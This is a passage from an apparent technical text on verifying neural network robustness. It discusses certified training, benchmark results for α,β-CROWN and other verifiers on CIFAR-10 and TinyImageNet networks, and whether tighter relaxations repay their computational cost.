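A certified accuracy is a valid lower limit only if the verifier that produced it is sound, and the competition also tests this assumption. NeuralSAT received 94 penalties for wrong answers or missing counterexamples, and α,β-CROWN received one. On a benchmark of vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's result may be correct, but the benchmark is unlikely to reveal a mistake, because its designers had removed most images for which an attack found a counterexample.

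### Networks trained to be verified

Certified training lowers an error computed from a verifier's bounds over a region around each training input, whereas ordinary training lowers the error on the input itself. Certified training therefore favors weights that make the bounds tighter, even when the network's true robustness stays the same.

Suppose the running example used u₂ = ReLU(x − b) instead of u₂ = ReLU(x), with b between 0 and 1 and x still in [−1, 1]. The true minimum of y is 1 for every such b, but at x = 0 the new chord allows u₂ to be as large as (1 − b)/2, so P₁'s lower bound is b. Training on the true worst case would give no reason to change b, but training on the bound would increase b until it reaches 1, where the neuron is always inactive and P₁ is exact.

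The network then computes y = 2|x| + 1, which no longer has the flat stretch between x = 0 and x = 0.5. If the task needed that stretch, certified training would have made the network somewhat less accurate but easier to verify.

The results of Salman and colleagues are consistent with this. At ε = 0.1, MLP-B had a clean accuracy of 95.9% after certified training, slightly below the 96.7% after adversarial training. However, its true robust accuracy was 85.6%, above the upper limit of 83.8% for the adversarially trained network. At ε = 0.3, clean accuracy fell to 60.8%.

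More recent figures come from a 2026 benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, with six convolutional networks trained using both an attack and interval bounds. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image to verify 10,000 test images on each network. The table's figures are percentages, and its last column adds the timeouts to certified accuracy. If the verifier settled all the remaining images, this sum is an upper limit on true robust accuracy.

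| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
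| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's. But the wide network has more than twice as many timeouts, and its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%, so the verifier's results don't show which network is more robust. When researchers rank networks by certified accuracy, they may partly be ranking them by how easy they are to verify.

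At 8/255, there are almost no timeouts, so tighter bounds could raise certified accuracy by little more than one percentage point. These networks are also much less accurate on unperturbed images, scoring below 58%.

A competition benchmark used sixty problems from these networks, favouring difficult ones. α,β-CROWN proved 27 properties, Vibecheck proved 22 and SuperSimple proved none. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each found 11 counterexamples. Even after certified training, the remaining hard images require splitting.

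The timeout rates may be low because certified training leaves fewer unstable neurons, as in the example with the bias b. Ladner and colleagues don't report how many neurons are unstable in these six networks, so their figures can't confirm this. Salman and colleagues describe an earlier method by Xiao and others that trained networks specifically to keep ReLUs stable. It made mixed-integer verification faster but reduced the networks' performance.

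Another 2026 benchmark approaches the question from the opposite direction. A program called Relusplitter makes stable neurons unstable without changing what the network computes, and its developers use it to produce harder problems. The running example shows how such a change can cause a loss. On [−1, 1], u₁ = x + 1 is stable, but the network could compute the same value as

u₁ = 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

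using two unstable neurons. Separate triangles then allow u₁ to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 at x = 0, although its real value is 1. P₁ loses nothing, because the equation ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x is linear and involves a single ReLU step. Reducing the number of unstable neurons can therefore help a triangle-based verifier a great deal without recovering any of the precision lost between layers.

Training doesn't necessarily require tight bounds. Salman and colleagues point out that carefully tuned training with interval bounds, which are among the loosest, had already produced state-of-the-art certified accuracy by 2019. The six networks in the table were also trained partly with interval bounds. Researchers can train with loose bounds and then verify the finished network with tighter ones.

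### Whether more precision is worth the computation

Mao and colleagues advise in their poster against giving up efficiency for more precision than current methods offer, but in the paper they suggest using efficient multi-neuron relaxations inside branch-and-bound.

The two recommendations are compatible if the poster's advice is only against trying to solve the whole problem with a single, ever more precise relaxation. Taken literally, though, the advice also discourages the paper's proposal, because a multi-neuron relaxation tightens the bound but makes each subproblem slower to solve.

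Total verification time is the number of subproblems multiplied by the average time each one takes. To prove that the outputs of six copies of the running example sum to more than 3, a verifier using triangles alone needs four splits in every branch, which gives 16 cases. Adding p₁ ≥ u₂ for one copy raises the starting bound by 1, so three splits are enough, which gives eight cases. The inequality is worth adding if it less than doubles the time per case. With inequalities for four copies, the verifier needs no splits.

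The 2019 experiments support the poster's advice for single-neuron relaxations. Getting the best possible triangle bounds took enormous computation, and on networks without certified training, those bounds still certified far fewer images than a mixed-integer solver with a time limit. Computing P₁ exactly for every subproblem would probably be a poor use of time too, since it is intractable in the worst case.

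Moderate increases in precision have worked better. In some experiments with MN-BaB and BICCOS, tighter bounds let the verifier prove more properties in less time on average, so spending computation on extra precision can be worthwhile.

The possible benefit also depends on the network. Tighter bounds or more time could add up to 14 points of certified accuracy for the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, but at most 1.3 points for the one at 8/255.
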